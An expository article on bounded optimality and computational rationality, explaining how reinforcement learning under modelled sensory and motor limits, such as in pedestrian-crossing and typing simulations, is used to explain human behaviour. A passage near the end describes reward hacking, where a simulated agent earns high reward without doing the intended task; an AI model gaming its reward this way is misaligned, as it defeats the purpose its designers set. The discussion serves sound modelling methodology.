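# Bounded optimality as a model of human behaviour: reinforcement learning under sensory and motor limits

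## What does it mean to be optimal within limits?

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour that an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) meets by doing as well as possible within its own limits. A limit, or bound, is any property of the senses, mind or body that restricts which behaviour is possible, such as vision that blurs away from the centre of gaze, or a hand that lands a few millimetres from its target. The idea took shape in artificial intelligence in the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers were working with a definition of rationality that no real machine could satisfy. Psychologists later turned it into a hypothesis about people, and the research programme that explains human behaviour as boundedly optimal is now called computational rationality. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) applies this approach to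 people using computers, with the core assumption that users do what is best for them, given the limits of their minds and their experience of the task.

### Perfect rationality

The older standard is perfect rationality: always take the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the decision-maker's point of view. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and add up the results:

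EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Here *a* is the action and the sum runs over the outcomes *o*. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified the rule by proving that, for anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of consistency conditions, the ideal choice is the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can follow the rule without being omniscient, and a perfectly rational gambler can still lose.

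Choosing the best action can take a great deal of calculation. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a driver on the way to give a talk who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for several miles. In principle the driver should simply take the route with the better chance of arriving on time. But to work out that chance properly, the driver would have to go through the branching tree of everything that might happen on either road, while steering and thinking about the talk. The driver also has to decide how long to think, how far ahead to plan and what to think about.

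Calculation takes time, and the situation changes meanwhile. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) illustrates this with tournament chess. A program that searched every line of play to the end would in principle find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock, so it would not play perfect chess. An essay on the website Edge gives the human example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

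### From good enough to the best program

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had raised this objection decades earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He found no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity do, or could, perform the calculations that economists ascribed to them. He proposed a simpler method, later called satisficing, in which a person sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and, since offers arrive one at a time, takes the first that is high enough. Simon also applied the idea to chess, where he estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ variations. By searching only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

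In the same paper, Simon wrote that some of the constraints on a decision lie "within the skin of the biological organism". His example was an animal's maximum speed, which restricts what it can choose to do just as a wall or a river does.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described two ways to compute a decision in practice. One is to find the exact optimum in a simplified picture of the world, and the other is to find a good-enough decision in a more realistic one. Satisficing takes the second approach, but it doesn't settle whether the agent could have done better with the same effort. A seller may have set the price too low, or might have done better with a quite different way of selling that took no more effort. Russell and Subramanian point out that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level, the threshold for "good enough",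 for certain problems, but that these researchers kept the rest of the agent's design fixed.

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good instead defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", distinguishing it from ordinary, "type I" rationality. A type II chess player carries out whichever sequence of calculations leads to the best move before time runs out. But choosing that sequence is also a calculation, which uses up time on the clock and is often harder than the original problem.

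Russell and Subramanian got out of this regress by changing what the agent's designer optimises. They took up a term, bounded optimality, that Eric Horvitz had used in 1987, and gave it an exact definition. An agent consists of a machine *M* and a program *l* that runs on it. The machine can run some programs and not others; write L(M) for the set that it can run. Now put the machine and its program into an environment *E*, let them run, and score the resulting course of events with a utility function. Call that score V(l, M, E). If the agent might meet several environments, V is the average over them, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is then

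l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M)

The bounded-optimal program is the one whose behaviour scores highest in environment *E* among all the programs that machine *M* can run. The definition of perfect rationality has the same form, except that the maximum runs over every conceivable mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, including mappings that no program on *M* could produce in time.

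Their toy example shows the difference. Suppose a machine has three procedures for making a decision. One takes 2 seconds and yields a decision worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the decision is due after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. An observer who knew the task but not the machine would call the result poor because a decision worth 0.7 exists, but this machine cannot reach that decision before the deadline.

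Bounded optimality optimises over programs, even though what counts in the end is what the agent does. One reason is that a designer controls the program, and the actions follow from it. The more important reason is that the standard becomes attainable. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules, whether or not anybody knows which. That program will sometimes make a bad move that more calculation would have avoided, but a program that calculated longer there would run short of time in other positions. Russell and Subramanian note that if the agent only ever had to make one decision in one situation, Good's standard and theirs would be the same.

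### A finger and a target

The limits in the definition can include noise in perception and movement. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), who brought the definition into psychology in full, treat such noise as a limit just like a small memory or slow thinking. Motor noise alone can show how the definition works.

Take a finger that has to touch a strip 10 mm wide. Landing between 0 and 10 mm earns 1 point. Landing below 0 costs 5 points, and landing above 10 earns nothing. The person chooses an aim *m*, and the finger lands around it with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error of standard deviation *s*. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The average score is

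V(m) = Φ((10 − m)/s) − 6 Φ(−m/s)

The first term awards a point for every landing short of 10 mm; the second takes that point back, and 5 more, for landings below 0. Shifting the aim slightly to the right pushes some landings over the right edge, at a loss of 1 point each, and rescues some at the left edge, at a gain of 6 each. Gain and loss balance where the bell curve is six times as high at 10 mm as at 0, and solving for that gives the best aim:

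m* = 5 + s² ln(6)/10

For s = 2 mm the best aim is 5.7 mm, a little right of centre. For s = 4 mm it is 7.9 mm. With the unsteadier hand, aiming there earns about 0.56 points a try, against 0.26 for aiming at the centre, even though it hits the strip less often (68 per cent of the time instead of 79). The landings cluster almost 3 mm to one side because that is the best aim for that hand, but they would look like a bias to somebody who knew only that the task was to hit the strip. A person with a steadier hand (s = 2 mm) who also aimed at 7.9 mm would earn about 0.85 points a try, compared with 0.97 for the best aim.

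In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the machine is the hand with its scatter, the programs are the possible aims, and the environment is the strip. An aim cannot be judged from a single landing. A 3 mm slip to the right scores nothing when the aim is at 7.9 mm, but would have scored a point from the centre. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy studied human movement in much this way, and Lewis and colleagues name their models as an existing case of explanation by bounded optimality.

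### How psychology took the idea over

Psychologists came to this question through a debate over whether people are rational. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others reported many experiments in which people systematically broke the rules of probability and expected utility. Many researchers concluded that the mind relies on heuristics, quick rules of thumb that often fail. In 1990, John Anderson instead proposed rational analysis, which derives the best behaviour from a person's goal and the structure of the environment, with as few assumptions as possible about mental limits. Anderson and his colleagues found, for instance, that memories fade at about the rate at which people stop needing them, so forgetting may be less of a defect than it seems. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he developed rational analysis furthest for memory and categorization.

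An analysis that assumes hardly any limits cannot explain errors that come from limits. It also leaves a practical problem, which *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints* (Howes, Lewis and Vera, 2009) addresses. People who respond slowly in an experiment may be unable to respond faster, or they may choose not to. The paper's main case was a task in which people named a tone aloud and then pressed a key in response to a visual pattern. They worked for points, and finally money, under a scheme that rewarded speed and penalised answers in the wrong order. Psychologists had long disagreed about why the second answer slows down when two such tasks come close together. Some thought that the mind can select only one response at a time, while others thought that people hold the second response back on purpose.

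Howes and colleagues treated the delay between the answers as a choice. Because response times vary from trial to trial, too short a delay risks giving the answers in the wrong order, while too long a delay wastes time. The trade-off is similar to the one in pointing with an unsteady finger. The researchers calibrated a model of mental processing times to each participant and calculated which strategy would earn that participant the most. They then tested this strategy against the remaining data, without adjusting it to fit them. It accounted for the response times of individuals as well as of the group.

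Five years later Lewis and colleagues generalised the method and introduced their sense of "computational rationality", partly to avoid the phrase "bounded rationality", which many readers had come to associate with a rejection of optimality. They extended the 1995 definition in a way that matters for people, by allowing the environment in which a person's habits formed to differ from the one in which an experimenter observes them. A habit can therefore be optimal in the first environment and look foolish in the second. They also required that a modeller say a limit explains a behaviour only if the same analysis without the limit fails to produce that behaviour.

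Gershman and colleagues use the same name with a different emphasis. For them the central matter is the price of computation: further thinking improves a decision by less and less while the cost of delay keeps mounting, so that at some point the agent should stop and act. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make this the core of a close relative, resource rationality, which Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) had proposed earlier. Out of all the heuristics a brain can execute, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

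expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

On this view, some of the famous biases are a reasonable consequence of saving effort. For example, people's numerical estimates drift towards whatever number they had in mind beforehand. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, models people as adjusting away from that number step by step, and stopping when the reduction in error from another step would not be worth the time. The model implies that the bias is stronger when time matters more and weaker when errors matter more, and two experiments supported this.

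Resource rationality mostly concerns the time and effort that thinking takes, while computational rationality, as Lewis and Howes practise it, also covers the limits of the eyes and hands. The two overlap so much that many authors cite them together.

### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

A short formula solves the aiming task, but typing a message or driving a car involves a long sequence of small decisions, each of which changes what comes next. For tasks like these, researchers usually have to search for the best behaviour by computer. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* (Chandramouli, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes how they do this, using terms from machine learning.

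The reward is the number the model maximises, and it represents what the modeller assumes the person cares about. In the aiming task this is points, and in typing it might be speed and few errors. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe or believe. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that yields high reward by trial and error in a simulated task. For example, a program without the formula for the best aim could try aims at random, record the points, and shift towards the aims that scored well. After enough tries with s = 4, it would settle near 7.9 mm.

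These models differ from ordinary reinforcement learning in where they place the limits. The modeller puts an internal environment, consisting of the person's own perception, memory and body, between the policy and the external environment (the road, the keyboard). The policy therefore works from blurred vision and incomplete memory, and an imprecise hand carries out its commands. Most current models express this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formalism for decisions by an agent that sees only part of its situation.

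Chandramouli and colleagues explicitly distinguish their use of reinforcement learning from its use as a theory of human learning, so the thousands of simulated tries in such a model do not stand for thousands of real ones. Lewis and colleagues had already drawn the general distinction between finding the best program, which is the theorist's job, and running it, which is all the person has to do. The person may have acquired the program through evolution, schooling, practice or imitation. The theory therefore does not require people to solve hard optimisation problems in their heads, which answers the common complaint that they could not.

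### How strong a claim?

Researchers in this field defend at least three different positions under similar words, and evidence that damages one of them can leave another untouched.

The boldest position is that people are boundedly optimal. Anderson's principle of rationality comes close to this, holding that the cognitive system "operates at all times to optimize" the organism's adaptation, although he allowed that evolution may reach only a local maximum. There is already some evidence against the position if it is taken literally. In experiments on choices between gambles, Lieder compared people with the best strategies a computer could discover under the same costs of looking up information. People did well but fell short of optimal, and were on average at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could have been.

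A more cautious position is that people come close to bounded optimality after practice, on tasks where they can learn which strategies work best. Howes and colleagues relied on this in 2009, giving participants thousands of trials and feedback on what each strategy earned. Lieder reports three supporting experiments, in which people who at first thought too little learned to think more, people who thought too much learned to think less, and people generally learned to fit their strategy to the problem. Unlike the bolder position, this one implies that beginners should deviate from the optimum and that the deviation should shrink with experience.

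On the most modest view, optimality is only a research tool. In *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) write that the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)", and that a failed prediction is a reason to revise the theory of the limits. Lieder and Griffiths likewise call resource rationality a "methodological device" and think it is too early to say how resource-rational people are.

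Whether behaviour counts as optimal can depend on which limits a model includes. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen found that people making quick judgements between two alternatives gather more evidence before answering than would maximise their rate of reward. This is a counterexample to the claim that people are boundedly optimal, unless the model leaves out limits that people face. Holmes and Cohen suggested that the behaviour might prove optimal once two missing limits are added: people misjudge how much time has passed, which pushes them towards slower decisions, and fine-tuning a strategy takes effort that may outweigh the gain.

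Critics of optimality models have long complained that the modeller's assumptions are arbitrary, and explaining every failure by adding a new limit invites that complaint. The complaint is weaker when the limits are measured separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain. If an experimenter infers the scatter of a person's hand movements, *s*, from the aim that person chose, the experimenter can make many different aims look optimal by choosing a suitable *s*. If the experimenter instead measures *s* beforehand, on separate trials, and finds 4 mm, the predicted aim is 7.9 mm. A practised person who keeps aiming at 6 mm then contradicts the prediction, unless the points matter to that person in some way the reward left out.

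## How is the best behaviour under given limits computed?

Deciding when to cross a road in front of a car is harder than aiming a finger at a strip, because the pedestrian must also choose how long to wait. Waiting gives the pedestrian a better estimate of the car's speed but leaves less time to cross. Researchers used reinforcement learning to search for the best moment to step out.

A model by Wang (2025) is simple enough to follow in full. It simulates a virtual-reality experiment in which people stood at a zebra crossing, looked right towards an oncoming car and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. The button moved them across the road at a fixed 1.31 metres per second, so they only had to decide when to go.

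### Inside and outside the simulated person

In each 0.1-second step of the model, the external environment first moves the car. In the internal environment, a simulated eye then measures the car's position with some random error, and a perceptual module combines this measurement with earlier ones to estimate the car's position and speed. The policy receives only this estimate and chooses Go or Not Go. After a Go, the simulated body takes a random time to react, 0.6 seconds on average, before it starts to walk. The external environment then computes whether the car hits the pedestrian, and the episode (one run of the task) ends with a reward.

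The modeller has some freedom over where to draw the line between the internal and external environments. Chandramouli and colleagues give the example of a typist's finger, which could be treated as internal, because it is part of the body, or as external, because it is an object at some point above the screen. They think any strict rule would be counterproductive.

Psychologists had built simulated people out of such parts before. Cognitive architectures, of which John Anderson's ACT-R is the best known, also have modules for vision, memory and movement, but hand-written rules determine what the modules do next. A rule for typing might be to look at the keyboard if the next letter has not been found. Chandramouli and colleagues object that such rules often rest on guesswork, and that modellers have to revise them by hand for every new situation or person. And if a modeller writes a rule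 because people behave that way, the rule cannot explain why they do.

A computationally rational model keeps the modules as the internal environment and replaces the rules with an optimised policy. The modeller can predict what happens with a different keyboard layout, or with a typist who cares less about errors, by changing the layout or the reward and computing the policy again. The drawback is that the modeller must now state what the person cares about and solve a difficult optimisation problem.

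### The parts of the problem

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes that problem formally. It has seven parts, (S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ).

| Part | Meaning | In the road-crossing model |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | The true situation | Where the pedestrian and the car are, the car's speed, the time |
| A, actions | What the agent can do | Go or Not Go |
| Ω, observations | What can reach the agent's senses | A noisy reading of the car's position |
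| T(s, a, s′), transition probabilities | How likely action *a* is to turn situation *s* into *s′* | After Not Go, the car has moved on by 0.1 s and the pedestrian is still at the kerb |
| O(s, a, o), observation probabilities | How likely the agent is to observe *o* in situation *s* after action *a* | Readings scatter around the true position, more widely when the car is far away |
| R(s, a), reward | What the agent gains or loses | +20 for a safe crossing, less a time cost of 0.01 × t; −20 for a collision |
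| γ, discount | How much a reward loses in value for each step of delay | 0.99 |

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The best policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward in the present step, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on.

### Belief states

A pedestrian cannot judge a car's speed from a single noisy reading of its position. In principle, the best decision could depend on everything the pedestrian has seen so far. The belief state condenses that history into a probability for each situation that might be the true one. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new belief *b′*:

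b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum over the old situations *s* predicts the current situation. The factor in front then gives more weight to situations in which the latest observation was likely.

Wang uses a Kalman filter for this, a standard method for tracking a moving object from readings with Gaussian error. Suppose the filter predicts that the car is 40 m away, with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the pedestrian's eyes measure 46 m, with a standard deviation of 6 m. The filter weights each figure by the inverse of its squared standard deviation, so the prediction counts four times as much as the measurement. The new estimate is 41.2 m, with a standard deviation of 2.7 m. The policy receives both the estimates and their uncertainty, so it can be more cautious when the pedestrian is unsure where the car is.

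The filter is based on the assumption that people interpret noisy sensory input in the statistically best way, which Wang supports with evidence from human perception. The simulated pedestrian therefore sees poorly but makes the best possible use of what it sees. A modeller who doubts this assumption can build in a less accurate module. In the touchscreen typing model that Chandramouli and colleagues use as their running example, what the typist holds in working memory becomes less certain over time.

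### What waiting is worth

The best policy satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over *a* of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

V*(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state *s* onward if it acts as well as possible. It equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The equation breaks a decision about a whole course of action into decisions about single steps. In a POMDP, the belief state takes the place of *s*.

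Suppose the road will be clear in 5 seconds, making it certain that crossing is safe. Ignoring the time cost, Go is worth 20 at that point. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 one step earlier and 19.6 two steps earlier. Fifty steps earlier, when the full 5 seconds remain, it is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 20, or about 12.1. Go ends the episode in Wang's model, so the discount applies only to the wait, not to the walk.

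Now give the pedestrian the chance to cross at once, with a probability *p* of being hit. The expected reward is

20(1 − p) − 20p = 20 − 40p

and going is better than waiting whenever this exceeds the value of waiting. The following sums use Wang's published settings, but they are an illustration and not a result of Wang's.

The time penalty, which represents being in a hurry, has little effect on the decision to cross. Wang lists *t* as a "time step" without giving a unit. If *t* is in seconds, waiting 5 seconds loses 0.05 points, and avoiding that loss justifies a collision risk of only 0.125 per cent. If it counts steps of 0.1 seconds, the wait loses 0.5 points and the justified risk is 1.25 per cent. The discount has a far larger effect. It lowers the value of waiting from 20 to 12.1, so a boundedly optimal pedestrian with these settings would cross at once at any collision risk below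 19.7 per cent.

Machine-learning engineers usually treat the discount as a technical setting that keeps training stable, with 0.99 a common default. In a model of a person, it acts as a strong preference. With a discount of 0.99 and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the acceptable risk is 19.7 per cent. Raising the discount to 0.999 would lower that risk to 2.4 per cent. Even keeping the discount at 0.99 and lengthening the time step to 0.2 seconds would lower it to 11 per cent.

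The discount matters most in the versions of the model with noisy vision, because a pedestrian with perfect sight knows whether the car will hit and does not have to gamble. The full model also includes a dislike of looming, which makes crossing in front of a close car less attractive. When a modeller fits the strength of that dislike to human data, part of the fitted strength may be compensating for the impatience that the discount introduces.

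In the doctoral thesis *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang (2026) tested how much the choice of reward matters by retraining the model with the crossing reward and the time penalty each multiplied or divided by five. The time penalty had the smaller effect, as one would expect if something else accounts for most of the hurry to cross. Wang did not vary the discount.

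### Three ways to find the policy

When a task has only a few possible situations, a computer can solve the Bellman equation exactly by working backwards, as in the example. Beliefs about a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so researchers approximate the solution to problems like this one.

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. Anyone who knew these values would have the best policy, which is to pick the action with the highest one. The algorithm starts with arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step:

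Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between the old guess and a better-informed one, which uses the reward *r* the agent has just received and the situation *s′* it has reached. The learning rate η sets how much of this difference to correct. Suppose the guess for waiting was 10, waiting brought no immediate reward, and the next situation appears to be worth 15. The better-informed guess is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, and with η = 0.1 the old guess rises to about 10.5.

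For a small problem, a table can hold all the guesses. In *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016) describe a model of a person searching an eight-item menu. Filling in the model's table took 20 million simulated searches. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the belief as input and outputs a Q value for each action. What it learns about a car 40 m away carries over to a car 41 m away. Wang trained such a network for 25,000 to 45,000 episodes, depending on the version of the model. At first the agent chose every action at random, to try the alternatives, but by the end it chose only one in a thousand that way.

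Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The network gives a probability for each action. The program plays a batch of episodes, works out which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those more probable and the others less so. A large change can ruin a working policy, so PPO removes the incentive for large changes. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, raising an action's probability from 0.5 to above 0.6 brings no further benefit until the program has played a fresh batch. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO for a follow-up model in which the pedestrian also chooses how fast to walk, from 20 possible speeds. The touchscreen typing model also uses PPO.

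Soft actor–critic (SAC) trains two kinds of network together: a critic that estimates Q values, and an actor that selects actions to which the critic gives high values. It suits actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to press a pedal, and it reuses stored experience from earlier episodes. SAC also maximises something slightly different, the reward plus a bonus for randomness:

Σ γᵗ [ rₜ + α H(π) ]

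H(π) is the entropy of the policy π, which measures how unpredictable its choice of action is, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives, but as a result the policy isn't quite the one with the highest reward. If a modeller leaves the random choices in the finished simulation, part of the simulated person's variability comes from α rather than from limits of the eyes or hands. In the thesis, Wang also warns against treating the choice of algorithm as "a purely technical detail", since it may influence which patterns of behaviour a model learns easily.

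As in other models of this kind, the training does not represent how people learn. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) say this explicitly about their simulated pedestrian in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper. The pedestrian begins training by stepping into the road at random, sometimes when a car is only a second away.

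A drawback of this separation is that the finished policy is fixed, so it does not gradually adapt to an unfamiliar keyboard as people do. Chandramouli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in computational rationality have not explored this kind of adaptation.

### One network for many people

Wang's full model describes a pedestrian by two non-policy parameters, the noise in the person's vision (σᵥ) and the strength of their dislike of looming (*c*). Each pair of values defines a different POMDP with its own best policy. Wang considered a grid of about a hundred pairs, and training a separate network for each would take a lot of computation.

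The alternative is to give the network the parameters as inputs. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for the simulated pedestrian's eyesight and dislike, and feeds them to the network along with the pedestrian's belief. Over thousands of episodes, the network learns a single function that chooses an action based on the belief and the two parameters, across their whole range. The modeller can then simulate a particular person by setting the two inputs, without retraining the network. The inputs select which policy the network produces, and Wang does not assume that pedestrians know their own visual noise as a number.

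The same method works for features of the task. The typing model draws a random keyboard as well as random cognitive parameters before each round of training, so that one policy can handle many layouts.

### Fitting the parameters to people

Up to this point the model contains no human behaviour. The last step is to find the parameter values that best describe each participant, while the weights of the network stay as they are. Wang did this by maximum likelihood. For every pair (σᵥ, *c*), the trained pedestrian went through each of the 14 traffic scenarios in the experiment many times, which gave a collection of simulated crossing times for each scenario. Kernel density estimation turns such a collection into a smooth curve by replacing each time with a small bump and adding up the bumps. The height of the curve at the moment when the participant really pressed the button shows how well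 the model anticipated that press. The likelihood of a pair is the product of these heights:

L(σᵥ, c) = Π pᵢ(tᵢ | σᵥ, c)

Here *tᵢ* is the participant's crossing time in scenario *i*, and *pᵢ* is the curve for that scenario. The pair with the highest likelihood then describes that participant.

This method is easy to apply to a single button press. For a long series of eye movements or a walking trajectory, however, the simulation almost never reproduces exactly what the person did, so the likelihood becomes impractical to calculate. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) instead compares summaries of the behaviour, such as average speed. The modeller first specifies which parameter values are plausible, draws some of them, runs the simulation with each, and measures how much the simulated and real summaries differ. The simplest version keeps the draws with the smallest differences, and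 their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

This takes a great many simulations. In the menu study by Kangasrääsiö and colleagues, each one took hours because every new parameter value required a newly trained policy. They used Bayesian Optimisation for Likelihood-Free Inference (BOLFI), which fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the discrepancies already measured. The model gives a predicted discrepancy and a margin of error for every untried value. BOLFI next tries the value where the lower end of that margin is lowest, because the predicted fit there is either good or so uncertain that it could be good. The researchers estimate that BOLFI needs three to four orders of magnitude fewer simulations than other ABC algorithms. In the follow-up pedestrian model, 80 rounds of BOLFI were enough to estimate five parameters for each participant. The discrepancy combined four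 measures: how often people crossed before a car that kept its speed, how often they crossed early before one that yielded, when they set off and how fast they walked.

A model can fit overall search times well and still be badly wrong about some searches. The menu model originally used a fixation time (how long the eye pauses on an item) of 400 milliseconds, taken from earlier literature, and predicted an average search time of 1.49 seconds, whereas people took 0.92 seconds. Fitting the fixation time to people's search times gave 244 milliseconds and a predicted average of 0.93 seconds. But when the menu did not contain the target, the simulated person searched four to six times as long as real people did.

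The researchers then fitted searches with and without a target separately, and added new assumptions one at a time: a delay for selecting an item, a memory for familiar menus, and some ability to see neighbouring items. The predictions improved, while the estimated fixation time went from 210 to 170, then 290, then 280 milliseconds. An estimate of eye movements from click times therefore depends on the model's other assumptions. Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* that an implausible fitted value may be compensating for a fault in the model's structure.

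Chandramouli and colleagues recommend a test called parameter recovery. The modeller simulates a person with known parameters, fits the model to the simulated data, and checks whether the fitted parameters match the known ones. If they do not, the parameters fitted to real people's data mean little, even if the model predicts behaviour well.

### When the policy is not the best one

Claims of bounded optimality depend on training finding the best policy or one close to it, and often nobody can check this directly. Deep reinforcement learning is unstable, and Chandramouli and colleagues admit that success depends partly on luck, including the random numbers used to start training. Wang stopped training when rewards stopped rising, which is sensible, but rewards can also level off at a mediocre policy.

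The original menu model, for example, learned to look at the top item first and then jump to the fifth, where the second group of related items began, much as people did. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues retrained the model three times, and none of the runs reproduced the jump. They suspect that several strategies are almost equally good and that training settles on one of them by chance. If so, the jump is weak evidence that people are boundedly optimal, since bounded optimality hardly favours it over the alternatives.

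Training is especially difficult when reward comes only at the end, as when a typist earns a reward only for a perfect sentence. Modellers often add intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. This can change which policy is best, and therefore the theory of what the person cares about. The best policy stays the same if the reward added at every step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the situation, such as minus the distance to the goal. If Φ is zero at the end of an episode, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting point, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Chandramouli and colleagues note that ad hoc bonuses are nevertheless more common.

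Reward hacking is a different fault, in which the agent earns a high reward without doing what the modeller intended. A simulated typist may press no keys at all if mistakes are penalised heavily enough. Wang's simulated pedestrian could have learned to always cross immediately, so the training included cars only one second away, when crossing immediately fails.

Engineers correct the reward until the agent behaves as intended. In a model of people, doing this can undermine the test. The typist who presses no keys is behaving optimally for the stated reward, which shows that the reward is wrong as an account of what typists want. But if the modeller keeps adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks human, the modeller has fitted the model to human behaviour, and its later agreement with people is weaker evidence for the model. Wang adjusted the values of ±20 by hand, but only until the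 simplest version of the model, with perfect vision and no dislike of looming, crossed reasonably.

The most serious error is to mistake an undertrained policy for a human limit. A simulated pedestrian who turns down safe gaps may be responding correctly to blurred vision, or the network may not have learned enough, and the results look the same either way. Besides the single network with parameters as inputs, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the hundred parameter pairs. The limits and rewards were identical, so perfect training would have produced equally good policies and practically the same fit to the human data. Instead, the log-likelihood (higher is better) was −533 for the single network and −572 for the separate ones. Removing the dislike of looming, one of the model's two main psychological assumptions, gave −588. Changing the training procedure therefore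 lowered the log-likelihood by 39, compared with 55 for removing the assumption. Chance in the simulations may account for part of both differences.

Modellers can guard against this by training each version several times from different random starts, and by training for longer to see whether the behaviour still changes. They can also test the algorithm on a case with a known answer. Wang's pedestrian with perfect vision should cross immediately when a gap is safe and should not cross in front of the car that is one second away. After training, it did exactly that. This result supports the algorithm, but it doesn't show that training found the best policy for the versions with noisy vision, where that policy is unknown.

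## How are the limits of eyes and bodies put into the model?

Before a computer can search for the best way to cross a road, the modeller has to decide how badly a pedestrian judges distance, how soon the legs respond and how much effort it takes to speed up. Yueyang Wang and colleagues made these decisions in three successive models. In the button-press model from the last section, the pedestrian only chooses when to cross. The walking model adds a choice of speed. The third model, from *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025), adds a driver who also has sensory and motor limits.

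### Distance as an angle

Someone looking along a flat road sees a distant car just below the horizon and a near car further down. For eyes at height *h* and a car at distance *d*, the angle below the horizon is arctan(h/d). Wang and colleagues assume that people judge distance from this angle, an idea that Teng Leng Ooi and colleagues had supported in 2001. They also assume that the eye measures the angle with a random error of the same size, σᵥ, however far away the car is. For a pedestrian standing close to the car's path, the error in judged distance is then

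σₓ = d − h / tan(arctan(h/d) + σᵥ)

If a pedestrian's eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, a car 20 m away appears 0.080 radians below the horizon. Adding an angular error of 0.01 radians, roughly the apparent width of the full moon, gives 0.090 radians. That is the angle of a car 17.8 m away, so the pedestrian misjudges the distance by about 2.2 m. At 60 m, the same angular error makes the car seem 43.6 m away, a misjudgement of about 16 m, which is roughly seven times as large as at 20 m.

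The formula covers only errors that make the car seem nearer. An error of 0.01 radians in the other direction makes the car at 60 m seem 96 m away, which is 36 m too far. The models use the smaller figure and spread the errors evenly on both sides, so they understate how often a pedestrian would make the more dangerous mistake of thinking the car is farther away than it is.

The size of σᵥ is uncertain. People with normal eyesight can make out details of about 0.0003 radians on an eye chart, and with an error that small the pedestrian would misjudge a car at 60 m by only 0.7 m. But judging an angle from a horizon that buildings may hide is harder than reading an eye chart. In the driver model, average values may lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1 radians. At 0.1 radians, the error at 60 m is 47 m.

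### Estimating speed from noisy glimpses

The simulated pedestrian gets readings of the car's position but none of its speed. Besides averaging each reading with its own prediction of the position, the Kalman filter uses the gap between the two to correct its estimate of speed:

v = v⁻ + L (y − x⁻)

Here *y* is the reading, and x⁻ and v⁻ are the predicted position and speed. L = C/(P + σₓ²), where P is the squared uncertainty of the predicted position and C is the covariance of the errors in position and speed, which measures how much they vary together. If the car is further along than predicted, it is probably also moving faster than estimated, so the filter raises the speed estimate. When the readings are very noisy, L is small, so the estimate changes little.

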